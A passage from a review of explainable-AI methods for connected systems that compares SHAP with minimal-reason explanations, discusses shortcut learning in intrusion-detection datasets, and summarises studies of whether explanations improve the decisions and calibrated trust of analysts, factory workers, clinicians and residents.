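The SHAP figures count every input with a positive score, however small. An analyst who looked only at the five largest would have a shorter list than most of the minimal reasons, but without their guarantee. VoTE-XAI also found one minimal reason faster, in 0.001 or 0.002 seconds compared with about 0.03 seconds for SHAP. Finding every minimal reason took up to 9 seconds per alert on the first dataset and averaged about 17 hours per attack type on the second.

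The methods' results differed for individual inputs. For one type of port scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal reasons, but its average SHAP score was close to zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani interpret such inputs as important ones that SHAP missed.

Both results can be accurate. Suppose the cold-room alarm has a rule that turns it off when the vibration sensor reads exactly zero, which happened in one in a thousand past records. On a warm, humid day with normal vibration, temperature and humidity no longer guarantee an alarm, so the minimal reason must include vibration. SHAP averages over past records, where the rule rarely applies, so vibration gets a score below 0.001. An engineer checking whether the alarm can fail needs to know about the rule, but an operator asking why today's score is high doesn't.

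The finding that minimal reasons are more stable also calls for some caution. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how much SHAP scores varied within each type of attack, but for VoTE-XAI they counted how often each input appeared. An input's score can vary a great deal while the input stays on the list. They also compared different attacks of the same type, not slightly altered copies of one attack, and it may be reasonable for a model to detect two floods by different signs.

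Explanations often disagree in broader comparisons. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations, each combining a model and an explainer, on each of their four datasets. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, and the average top-five overlap was between 0.17 and 0.32. An overlap of 0.25 means that two lists share only two of their five inputs. Many of these pairs involve different models, which may actually rely on different inputs. But in one comparison that used the same neural network, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14.

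Agreement between two explainers is weak evidence that either is faithful to the model. The rule-abiding versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had rank correlations above 0.91 on three of the datasets, but they were applied to the same network and used the same rule for choosing reference inputs. If that rule was unsuitable, both could be misleading in the same way. When two explainers disagree about an important input, an engineer can change that input, run the model again, and see which explanation matches the result.

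### The input called "Number"

Tolay's test of a single input shows that removing an input can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. The input, Number, is the count of packets summarised in a record. It scored far higher than the other inputs on XGBoost's built-in importance measure, which is separate from SHAP. Tolay then retrained the model without it.

| Model | F1 with Number | F1 without Number |
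|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.98365 | 0.98363 |
| Decision tree | 0.98106 | 0.98131 |

On the balanced test set, detection barely changed, and the decision tree raised fewer false alarms (0.82% of normal records instead of 0.97%).

This does not show that the original XGBoost model ignored Number, because retraining produces a different model. Retraining shows only whether the remaining inputs hold enough information to do the job. For example, a model that reads one of two identical thermometers fails if someone unplugs that thermometer. If a developer instead retrains the model without it, the new model learns to read the other thermometer and works just as well.

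The remaining inputs held plenty of information. Tolay measured how well individual inputs separate attacks from normal traffic, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The input Number scored 0.94, but an indicator of encrypted web traffic scored 0.86 and several others scored between 0.7 and 0.81.

An engineer could test how much the original model relied on Number by keeping the model unchanged, shuffling the values of Number between records, and counting how many verdicts changed. Tolay did not report such a test, so the built-in importance remains the best evidence that the original model used Number heavily. Tolay's narrower conclusion, that good detection on this dataset does not depend on Number alone, is sound.

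Number may separate the traffic so well because of how the researchers grouped packets when they built the dataset. Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) report in *CICIoT2023* that they summarised normal traffic and the quieter attacks in groups of 10 packets, and floods in groups of 100, to even out the amount of data. In Tolay's data, the median value of Number is 10 for normal traffic and 100 for attacks, which suggests that Number largely records the size of these groups. This isn't certain, because *CICIoT2023* gives a maximum of 15 for Number, so Tolay seems to have used a different release of the data.

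If the suspicion is right, Number would be worthless on a real gateway. A gateway has to group packets before it knows whether they belong to an attack, so it could not use a larger group for floods. Removing Number might not solve the problem, because the retrained models could have inferred the group size from other inputs, such as total length, which is usually greater for 100 packets than for 10.

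### Finding shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it learns a quirk of the dataset instead of signs of an attack. The attackers' network addresses may have been such a quirk in the data from the simulated intensive care unit. Explanations are useful because a person who sees the quirk near the top of a ranked list of features may recognise it.

*AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes*, by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), introduced Trustee, an early tool for this purpose in network security. Trustee trains a decision tree to imitate a black-box model, and an expert reads the tree for suspicious rules. Its developers used it to show that published models with excellent test scores had learned shortcuts. Because the tree is a post-hoc explanation, the expert also has to check how often it agrees with the model. In 2023, Drichel and Meyer applied gradient-based explanations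 to models that detect botnets (networks of hijacked devices) from the domain names they generate. According to Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, the explanations revealed a bias, and detection got worse once the researchers removed it.

Newer datasets have similar problems. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined a dataset of 3.6 million traffic records from a laboratory IoT network. One machine launched 99.5% of the attack traffic in six of the seven categories. The dataset's creators also recorded each kind of attack in a separate period, so the time of a record was enough to identify the kind of traffic it contained.

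Roy and Minu trained models with and without this information. The clearest effect was on ARP spoofing, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between other devices. LightGBM, a tree-based model, caught 36% of this traffic when it used only measurements such as packet sizes and timing within a connection. It caught 99.5% when it also had the date and time of each record, but it had not become any better at recognising spoofing.

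Roy and Minu tested the model on recordings kept out of the training data, but this did not reveal this shortcut because those recordings came from the same periods as the rest. The model's overall score on them rose from about 93% to 99%, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have chosen the model that relied on the calendar.

Removing device addresses from the data may not be enough to stop a model from relying on details specific to the laboratory. When Roy and Minu removed only the devices' network and hardware addresses, LightGBM's overall score fell only from 88.4% to 88.1%. They argue that the models had also relied on port numbers and protocol details specific to the laboratory. The score rose to 92.6% when they removed those too, but scores varied by six to eight points between runs, so the improvement could be partly chance.

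In another case, Roy and Minu may have blamed a single input too quickly. Three of their four models caught 28% of DNS beaconing, in which an infected device sends quiet signals disguised as ordinary address lookups. All four caught none when given only the behavioural measurements. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address, but they had also removed ports and protocol details. They did not use explanation methods, but an attribution for the detected beacons could have helped show which of these inputs the models had used.

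In the 5G comparison, both explainers may have found a shortcut that the model used. In the dataset of floods and port scans, an input called Seq had the highest SHAP scores across the attack types, and for all but one type it appeared in every minimal reason. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Seq as a flow sequence number and take its frequent appearance in the explanations as a sign that it is relevant to attacks. If it only counts connections in the order they were recorded, it reflects when an attack took place, not what the attacker did. Someone familiar with the recording software would have to settle the question, because SHAP and VoTE-XAI can show only that the model used the number.

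It is easier to find a problem with a model from an explanation than to rule one out. A list with the date at the top is an obvious warning, but one with total packet length at the top looks sensible even if the model is using that total to detect the size of the group. People can also manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on. Testing the model on another network, with different devices, attackers and recording methods, gives stronger evidence that it reflects the real world.

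### From what the model used to what happened

Even a faithful explanation of a model that works well on other networks does not show what caused an event. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that some of the inputs in the minimal reasons have a clearer causal meaning than those SHAP highlights. One example is the delay in the opening exchange of a connection, which certain floods and scans disturb. The link between that delay and those attacks is well established, but the evidence for it comes from research on networks, not from VoTE-XAI, whose guarantee covers only the model's output.

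To investigate a cause, someone has to change the physical system or find a case where something else changed it. In the cold room, an engineer could leave the door open for an hour when the compressor is known to be healthy. If the model warns of a failure, it has raised a false alarm because the room is warm. If the compressor keeps running normally, the engineer also has some evidence that an hour of warm air does not make it fail. Rerunning the model with a lower temperature would not have shown either of these things.

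## Where have explanations helped people who run or use connected systems?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who receives it. A cold-room operator who gets an alarm, for example, has to decide whether to call an engineer, move the food or ignore the alarm. Researchers could test whether explanations improve that decision by giving some operators the alarm alone and others the same alarm with an explanation, then comparing how often each group chooses correctly.

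Much of the research doesn't show whether explanations helped the people who run or use these systems. Wang, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques*, applied SHAP and LIME to models that detect attacks on connected devices. They write that the explanations allow users to understand and trust the results, but the measures they name are accuracy, precision and recall, which all describe how well the detector works. Their decision tree was right 99.68% of the time on one dataset, a score that doesn't depend on whether anyone saw an explanation.

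Other researchers ask people to rate explanations or say what they would like to see. The answers can reveal confusing wording, but people may like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

### Security analysts at work

Many large organisations employ analysts to decide which alerts from their security software to investigate. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per team, of which 62% are ignored.

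Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, tested explanations in a working team of eleven analysts. A classifier labelled suspicious files, such as PDFs, as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers added a chart of the ten features that most influenced each label, computed with TreeSHAP. Red bars marked features that suggested malware, and green bars marked those that suggested a harmless file.

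The researchers logged the analysts' actions for 36 days before adding the chart and 43 days after. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for further action. The analysts opened an older explanation tool for two of the nine alerts promoted in the first period, and the new chart for two of the eight promoted in the second.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the chart did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but analysts opened it only twice, which is too few times to tell. They also compared the analysts' decisions with the classifier's label, which may have been wrong. The finding that analysts seldom opened the chart is better supported, although it covers only promoted alerts. Explanations might have been more useful for the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, because wrongly dismissing one could let malware through.

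The chart was inside a menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. A more basic reason to ignore it was that the classifier was only one of several sources of evidence. Analysts could also examine a file directly, which could be a quicker way to find out whether it was malicious than working out why the classifier had flagged it.

Three people who maintained the model showed more interest. Their work included finding its mistakes, determining the correct labels and adding useful examples to the training data. In interviews, all three said the chart should show the model's confidence. They also needed to see the total evidence for and against each label, because the top ten features accounted for only part of it.

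Analysts' stated preferences are consistent with how this team behaved. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted a short reason for the alert, supporting evidence such as a known malicious web address, and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions during live work. Context from their own organisation also mattered, such as who used a computer and how valuable it was. Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported, so their preferences are a poor measure of whether explanations improve decisions.

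The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies similar obstacles: poor integration with analysts' existing tools, explanations that don't correspond to security concepts, and delays during live investigations.

### When the explanation is on the same screen

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) removed the obstacle of a separate program by showing each simulated alert on the same screen as an AI recommendation and an explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Each participant handled four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

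| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences giving reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The last option did significantly better than confidence or text alone, but not significantly better than the counterfactual. There were 96 decisions for each kind of explanation, and the best kind had about 16 more correct decisions than the worst.

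Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment can compare explanations but can't show how much they help overall. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were right 90% of the time, participants would have done better by always following them.

Some of the explanations also supplied extra evidence. In one counterfactual, the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The analyst learns from this that the address is on the list, which is useful however the model works and is not shown in a confidence display.

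Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary. The experiment shows how people decide when an explanation is in front of them, but people in a busy security team may not read it.

Other tools have been tested less directly. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a system that picks out the unusual steps in an attack, such as a web server starting a command program that then reads a password file. In a case study, its developers and their peers judged the explanations helpful. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that selects the information most relevant to an alert. Its user study compared aided and unaided work, but the participants were not security experts.

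These studies are mostly about office computers and company networks. People who look after connected cameras and thermostats face similar decisions, often with less training and no colleague to ask.

### Reversing an automatic block

A gateway that acts on its own alerts can cut off a harmless device before anyone has looked at the evidence. To limit the damage, *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* proposes that the AI model supply only a risk score and a separate controller choose the response, based on the score, the model's confidence, and the device's role and importance. The controller might watch the traffic more closely, slow it down or block it temporarily. Disruptive actions expire automatically, and the most disruptive ones normally require stronger evidence or a person's approval if the device is critical, such as a patient monitor.

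The explanation is meant to help an administrator decide whether to keep, narrow or lift the restriction. It would describe a camera's suspicious traffic in plain words. Unlike a list of SHAP scores, it would also state that the gateway had temporarily slowed the camera and how the traffic differed from that camera's usual behaviour.

The gateway acts without waiting for the explanation, so an explanation can't prevent a wrong block, but it may help someone end it early or stop it happening again. Suppose a thermostat's manufacturer moves its cloud service to new servers overnight, and the gateway blocks the unfamiliar traffic. If the explanation shows the new addresses, and not just a risk score of 0.93, an administrator can check that they belong to the manufacturer, lift the block and add them to a list of permitted destinations.

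An attacker could try to overwhelm people with more alerts than they can read. Proposed defences include grouping alerts, limiting their rate and explaining only selected events.

Plain messages of this kind are close to what analysts say they want, but the framework is only a design and nobody has tested it with administrators. Its planned comparison of versions with and without explanations would measure computational overhead, not usefulness. A test of usefulness could include some wrong blocks and measure how quickly administrators lifted them. It would also need to measure how often they lifted correct blocks, because a persuasive explanation could lead them to restore an infected device.

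### Finding a hidden camera

*rCamInspector* (Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for network administrators who want to know whether someone has connected a hidden camera, such as one built into a light bulb or clock. The researchers collected 38 GB of traffic, including recordings from six cameras. One model distinguishes camera traffic from video calls, video-sharing services and everything else with 92% accuracy. A second identifies which of the six cameras is present with 99% accuracy.

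They explained both models with SHAP and LIME and calculated a consistency score for each. The score compares the ranking of inputs before and after small changes to the data, and a score of 1 means the order stays the same.

| Question for the model | SHAP consistency | LIME consistency |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of traffic is this? | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Which camera is this? | 0.71 | 0.86 |

SHAP was more consistent for the first model and LIME for the second. Chaudhary and colleagues treat consistency as part of faithfulness, but it measures stability. They also report a perfect score for sufficiency, which tests whether the top-ranked inputs alone can reproduce the model's output. They conclude from these two tests that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy.

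An administrator might still find the explanations unhelpful. For all four kinds of traffic, LIME's top reason was that the connection contained no reset flags, which are signals that end a connection abruptly. A reason that applies equally to a hidden camera and a video call can't explain why the model chose one over the other. SHAP also ranked the same input first for all four, though different values of that input might point to different kinds of traffic.

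The administrator also has to find the camera. The models are designed not to use network addresses, so they are less likely to memorise the devices in the laboratory. An alert would therefore need the address from the original traffic record, and someone would have to match it to a room. The researchers tested the models and the explanations, but not whether administrators found cameras faster.

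### Factory workers checking circuit boards

The strongest test of human performance comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked factory workers to approve or reject circuit boards based on photographs. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 boards, or about ten seconds per board. Of these, 28 had defects such as a missing or wrong component.

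The researchers randomly divided the workers into two groups. Both groups had the same photographs, time limit and quality scores from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap that highlighted where each board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

Workers with the heatmap did 7.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 12.0). The heatmap was the only difference, so the experiment separates the effect of the explanation from that of having AI help.

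The AI was already very accurate. Based on the published rates, it would have missed 2 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly rejected 3 of the 172 good ones at the cutoff of 90. Workers could therefore do well by following the score, and the heatmap may have helped partly by making them more willing to follow it. The heatmap might be less helpful, or even harmful, with a model that made more mistakes.

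The heatmap also suited the task because it directed workers to evidence they already knew how to judge. If it highlighted an empty space where a component should be, a worker could look at that part of the photograph and confirm the fault within seconds.

### Technicians and predicted faults

A technician who receives a warning about a motor or a truck usually can't check it easily, because the evidence may be a pattern in vibration or pressure over several hours, and the fault may not have happened yet.

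*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which uses data from a Portuguese metro operator, describes different explanations for different staff. Machine-learning specialists receive a list of influential features, such as a frequency measure computed from reservoir readings over a window of time. Maintenance experts receive a plain-language explanation and a dashboard that shows current values beside normal and abnormal patterns. The dashboard is sensible because it lets a technician compare a pressure curve with a normal one, but it would take a test with technicians to show that it leads to better repairs.

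False alarms make such a test especially important. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov et al., 2026) predicted failures of a component in Scania trucks and used SHAP to explain the predictions to engineers and fleet managers. Of the 5,045 trucks in the test data, the model put 3,052 in the most urgent category, but 2,928 of those (96%) belonged in the category furthest from failure. It gave some level of warning for 128 of the 142 trucks that were approaching failure.

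This may be a reasonable trade-off, because models in the study are scored by the total cost of their mistakes, and a breakdown can cost far more than an inspection. But a fleet manager would have to deal with thousands of unnecessary warnings. SHAP could show which readings led to each warning, but the readings behind a false warning may look just as alarming as those behind a correct one. A mechanic might do better by combining the explanation with information the model doesn't have, such as a recent repair. The reported results cover the model's predictions, not whether mechanics could tell correct warnings from false ones.

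In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), developers and factory workers rated explanations that a language model had written about machine-learning models in manufacturing. Both groups gave middling to high ratings, but the workers' ratings varied more, and undefined technical terms confused some workers. Participants preferred a short summary first, with more detail available if they wanted it. These findings can improve the wording of explanations, but the ratings don't show whether a worker using them would diagnose a fault correctly.

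*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system that leaves the final decision to an engineer, who can replace an unsuitable recommendation. The system then uses the correction to improve its models. Its developers consider the requirement for understandable results met because the model uses decision trees. An engineer may well understand a small tree, but the developers would need to observe engineers to know whether they notice and correct bad recommendations.

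Energy research has a similar gap between producing explanations and using them. Lukassen and colleagues had language models, rather than residents, rate their explanations of household electricity forecasts. The study of the apple cold room in Stellenbosch measured the speed and reliability of the equipment.

### People at home

Residents usually have no dashboard, no training and little interest in how a model works. They tend to ask practical questions, such as why the heating is on or why it did not come on this morning.

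Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested two kinds of explanation in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). They showed more than 200 people examples of how a context-aware system behaved, with automatically generated explanations, and then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted improved understanding and strengthened feelings of trust. Explanations of why it had not acted in another way led to lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately.

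The "why not" result is a problem for designers because people often want an explanation when something they expected didn't happen. To explain why the heating stayed off, a system may have to describe several unmet conditions, leaving the resident to work out which one matters. The experiment measured understanding directly, which is better evidence than a rating, but it did not measure whether people ran a home more comfortably or used less energy.

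For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest thermostat, which learns a heating schedule from the changes residents make. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants generally liked the thermostat but found its learning features less useful and intuitive than expected. They had difficulty understanding how it worked, and it could not infer why they had changed the temperature.

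An explanation could help a resident understand why a thermostat changed its schedule. The thermostat might show, for example, that it added a 7 a.m. warm-up because the resident had turned up the heating on three mornings. If the resident had done so only because a guest was staying, the explanation would not fix the schedule. The resident would also need a way to tell the thermostat to ignore those mornings.

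Security alerts are a harder problem because most residents don't know what a suspicious connection looks like. In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025) used a language model to turn technical alerts into messages for households. They recruited 130 people online, and each person rated 30 messages on a scale of 1 to 7. Each message had two or four steps and was written for beginners, intermediate users or experts.

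| Level of message | How understandable? | How likely to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Intermediate | 4.52 | 4.34 |
| Expert | 3.60 | 3.81 |

The intermediate messages did best among people with both high and low technical skill. Jüttner and colleagues note that some beginner messages contained awkward or generic advice, such as consulting a cybersecurity expert, which may have lowered their ratings. Longer messages increased people's stated willingness to act at the beginner level, but not at the expert level. Even the best average was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

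The sample message contains more instruction than explanation. It alerts the owner of a smart speaker to a possible security problem, then recommends restarting and updating the speaker and changing the Wi-Fi password. It doesn't mention what the speaker did or how certain the detection is, so the owner can follow the steps but can't judge whether the alert is a mistake.

The alerts were hypothetical, and 68% of participants rated their own technical skill as above average. It is much easier to say that one would probably change a password than to change it and reconnect every device in the house. A field trial would have to measure how many people completed the steps and whether the problem went away.

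### Wearables and medical images

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that monitor factory workers, describes a wearable fatigue monitor developed by Mohapatra and colleagues. SHAP analysis showed that the monitor relied mainly on chest movement and maximum heart rate. A dashboard displays the worker's physiological signs and a fatigue score in near real time.

The monitor's developers intend it to help with work scheduling, but the dashboard doesn't show supervisors how to respond to a high score. A supervisor might give the worker a break, move them to lighter work or check whether the sensor has slipped. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* uses this case to argue that feature scores are useful to data scientists but rarely give factory staff something to act on.

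Better measurements of performance come from a study of medical images. Senoner and colleagues repeated their factory experiment with radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw a heatmap as well as the AI's score did 4.7 percentage points better than those who saw only the score (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). This AI was less accurate than the one in the factory. Its published rates imply that, on its own, it would have missed 2 of the 7 X-rays with lesions and raised false alarms on 3 of the other 43.

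The benefit therefore extended beyond circuit boards and nearly perfect models. But a radiologist can inspect the highlighted part of the X-ray, whereas a nurse monitoring a patient at home may see only a rise in heart rate and a risk score. To decide whether to call an ambulance, the nurse may need to know whether the patient is exercising, has missed a dose of medicine or is wearing the sensor properly, none of which a heatmap over the heart-rate trace would show.

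*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a wider review, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. Of its 87 studies comparing people with and without AI help, 76 reported positive results, but that figure covers the AI's help as a whole, not explanations specifically. Frequent false alarms and poor integration with clinicians' work added to the burden of checking the AI's output.

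In their work on connected medical devices, Georgiades and Hussain used SHAP to choose which packet fields a detector needed. This helped the detector's developers, but the study did not test explanations for hospital staff.

### Debugging, operating, contesting and reassuring

In connected systems, a developer may use an explanation to find faults in a model, and a worker may use one to make an operational decision. Someone affected by a decision may use an explanation to challenge or reverse it. An explanation may also simply make people more comfortable with the system.

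| Use | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Explanations have exposed shortcuts in network-security models | Mostly cases reported by researchers, without a comparison group |
| Operating | Senoner and colleagues' randomised experiments with factory workers and radiologists | The evidence was visible in an image that the person could check |
| Contesting | Designs that let administrators lift blocks and engineers correct recommendations | No measurements of whether explanations lead to better corrections |
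| Reassuring | Lim, Dey and Avrahami's finding of stronger trust | Stronger trust may be misplaced |

The evidence is strongest for operating connected systems, because only the experiments with factory workers and radiologists compared the same AI with and without an explanation and measured the decisions of people who do the work. That evidence is strongest for visual inspection and may not apply to network traffic or vibration. One reason for caution is that the security analysts seldom opened their chart.

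When people can't judge the data by eye, explanations have helped developers debug models more than they have helped analysts review alerts. A developer has time to investigate an odd ranking and can test it by changing the input or collecting new data, while an analyst with a queue of alerts may have only a few minutes. Model maintainers' interest in the same charts that analysts ignored is consistent with this difference, but the evidence for it comes from three interviews.

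People need more than an explanation to contest a system's decision. An administrator needs permission to lift a block, and a resident needs a control that overrides the thermostat. Developers can provide both, and make automatic restrictions expire, without waiting for better explanations. They could then study real corrections, including cases where the person was wrong to overrule the system.

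## Do explanations lead people to trust these systems when they should?

Developers often justify explanations by saying that they increase trust. More trust helps if an operator has been ignoring a good alarm system, but does harm if the operator already believes too many of its mistakes. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) uses "disuse" for ignoring a correct output and "overtrust" for acting on a wrong one. It found that research on explanations concentrates on preventing disuse and neglects overtrust, although an explanation can also give people a reason to reject an output.

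### Measuring trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I trust this alarm". They measure reliance, which is a behaviour, by counting how often people act on the system's output. An operator may act on a cold-room alarm they distrust because nobody is free to check the room, or ignore an alarm they have praised when it sounds at night. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that clinicians' reliance on AI can vary even when their reported confidence stays the same.

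Neither measure shows whether trust is calibrated. To find out, researchers must also know which outputs were right, and count separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones.

Those counts can still overstate the AI's influence, because an operator who accepts a correct alert might have made the same decision without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance on right and wrong advice. In 20 of them, participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Researchers can then calculate how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. This procedure is less realistic for connected systems, where operators often don't look until an alert prompts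 them.

### An example with 100 alerts

Suppose a monitoring system sends an operator 100 alerts about failing compressors, and 80 of the alerts are correct. The table compares the operator's decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Right alerts rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 10 | 18 |
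| Wrong alerts rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The number of alerts the operator accepts rises from 80 to 96, but the number of correct decisions stays at 80, because eight of the 16 extra alerts accepted are right and eight are wrong. The operator could also have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every alert unread.

With explanations, the operator became worse at telling right alerts from wrong ones. The acceptance rate rose from 87.5% to 97.5% for right alerts and from 50% to 90% for wrong ones. A researcher who compared only the total acceptance rates would miss this. Without explanations, the operator accepted half of the wrong alerts, even though the total acceptance rate of 80% matched the system's 80% accuracy and looked like perfect calibration.

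The same number of correct decisions can lead to different results. If a missed compressor failure spoils £10,000 of food and a needless visit costs £200, the operator's mistakes cost £102,000 without explanations and £23,600 with them. Accepting every alert would have cost £4,000, so the saving comes from accepting more alerts, not from understanding them. Explanations would increase the losses if accepting a wrong alert did more damage than rejecting a correct one, for example by disconnecting a patient monitor that was working properly.

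### What ratings of trust show

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The paper reports 0.196 in its table, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218, and 0.194 in its text. Both figures are weak, since a perfect correlation would be 1. Squaring either gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

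Results also differ widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the correlation could range from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

A correlation can't show that explanations caused the trust. Developers may explain their better systems more thoroughly, or people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly. The correlation also can't show whether the system deserved the trust. Sixty of the studies used surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so the combined figure gives little information about whether people accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

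An experiment can test whether explanations cause people to trust a model more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained a model, including SHAP plots and heatmaps, for uses such as credit risk and circuit-board inspection. Each person saw every chart with and without a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the model worked and how much they trusted its prediction.

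| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated difference | Effect size (*d*z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of participants' changes. Both ratings rose modestly, and they rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar.

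These are measures of perceived understanding and perceived trust. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people had understood the model correctly, or whether they accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones. The text also gave people reasons for trust that were unrelated to the prediction in front of them and would be just as encouraging if it were wrong. The prompt asked the language model to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any accuracy improvements. For the circuit board, the text reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, the result of the Siemens factory experiment.

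### Experiments in which the AI was wrong

Researchers can test whether explanations protect people from an AI system's errors only if the system makes some. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one, and a random half also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps over the chest X-rays.

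| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but clearly did not undo the harm. They did contain a visible clue to the problem, because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

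Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) later found similar results in a very different task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written reasons for the advice. Others saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and some saw both the reasons and the separate verdicts.

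| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written reasons | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Written reasons increased correct decisions by about three percentage points, because people accepted more of the right advice. They did not become better at rejecting wrong advice, and separate verdicts made them significantly worse at it. Even participants who saw both the reasons and the verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, when they could have scored 75% by always following the AI.

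People followed the AI's advice more often when they could see that the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts matched, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. An operator might be similarly reassured by two thermometers that agree because both hang beside an open door. Agreement between independent sensors is often informative, though, so a dashboard shouldn't necessarily hide it.

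Reviews of medical studies report mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

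### Do explanations expose errors or persuade people?

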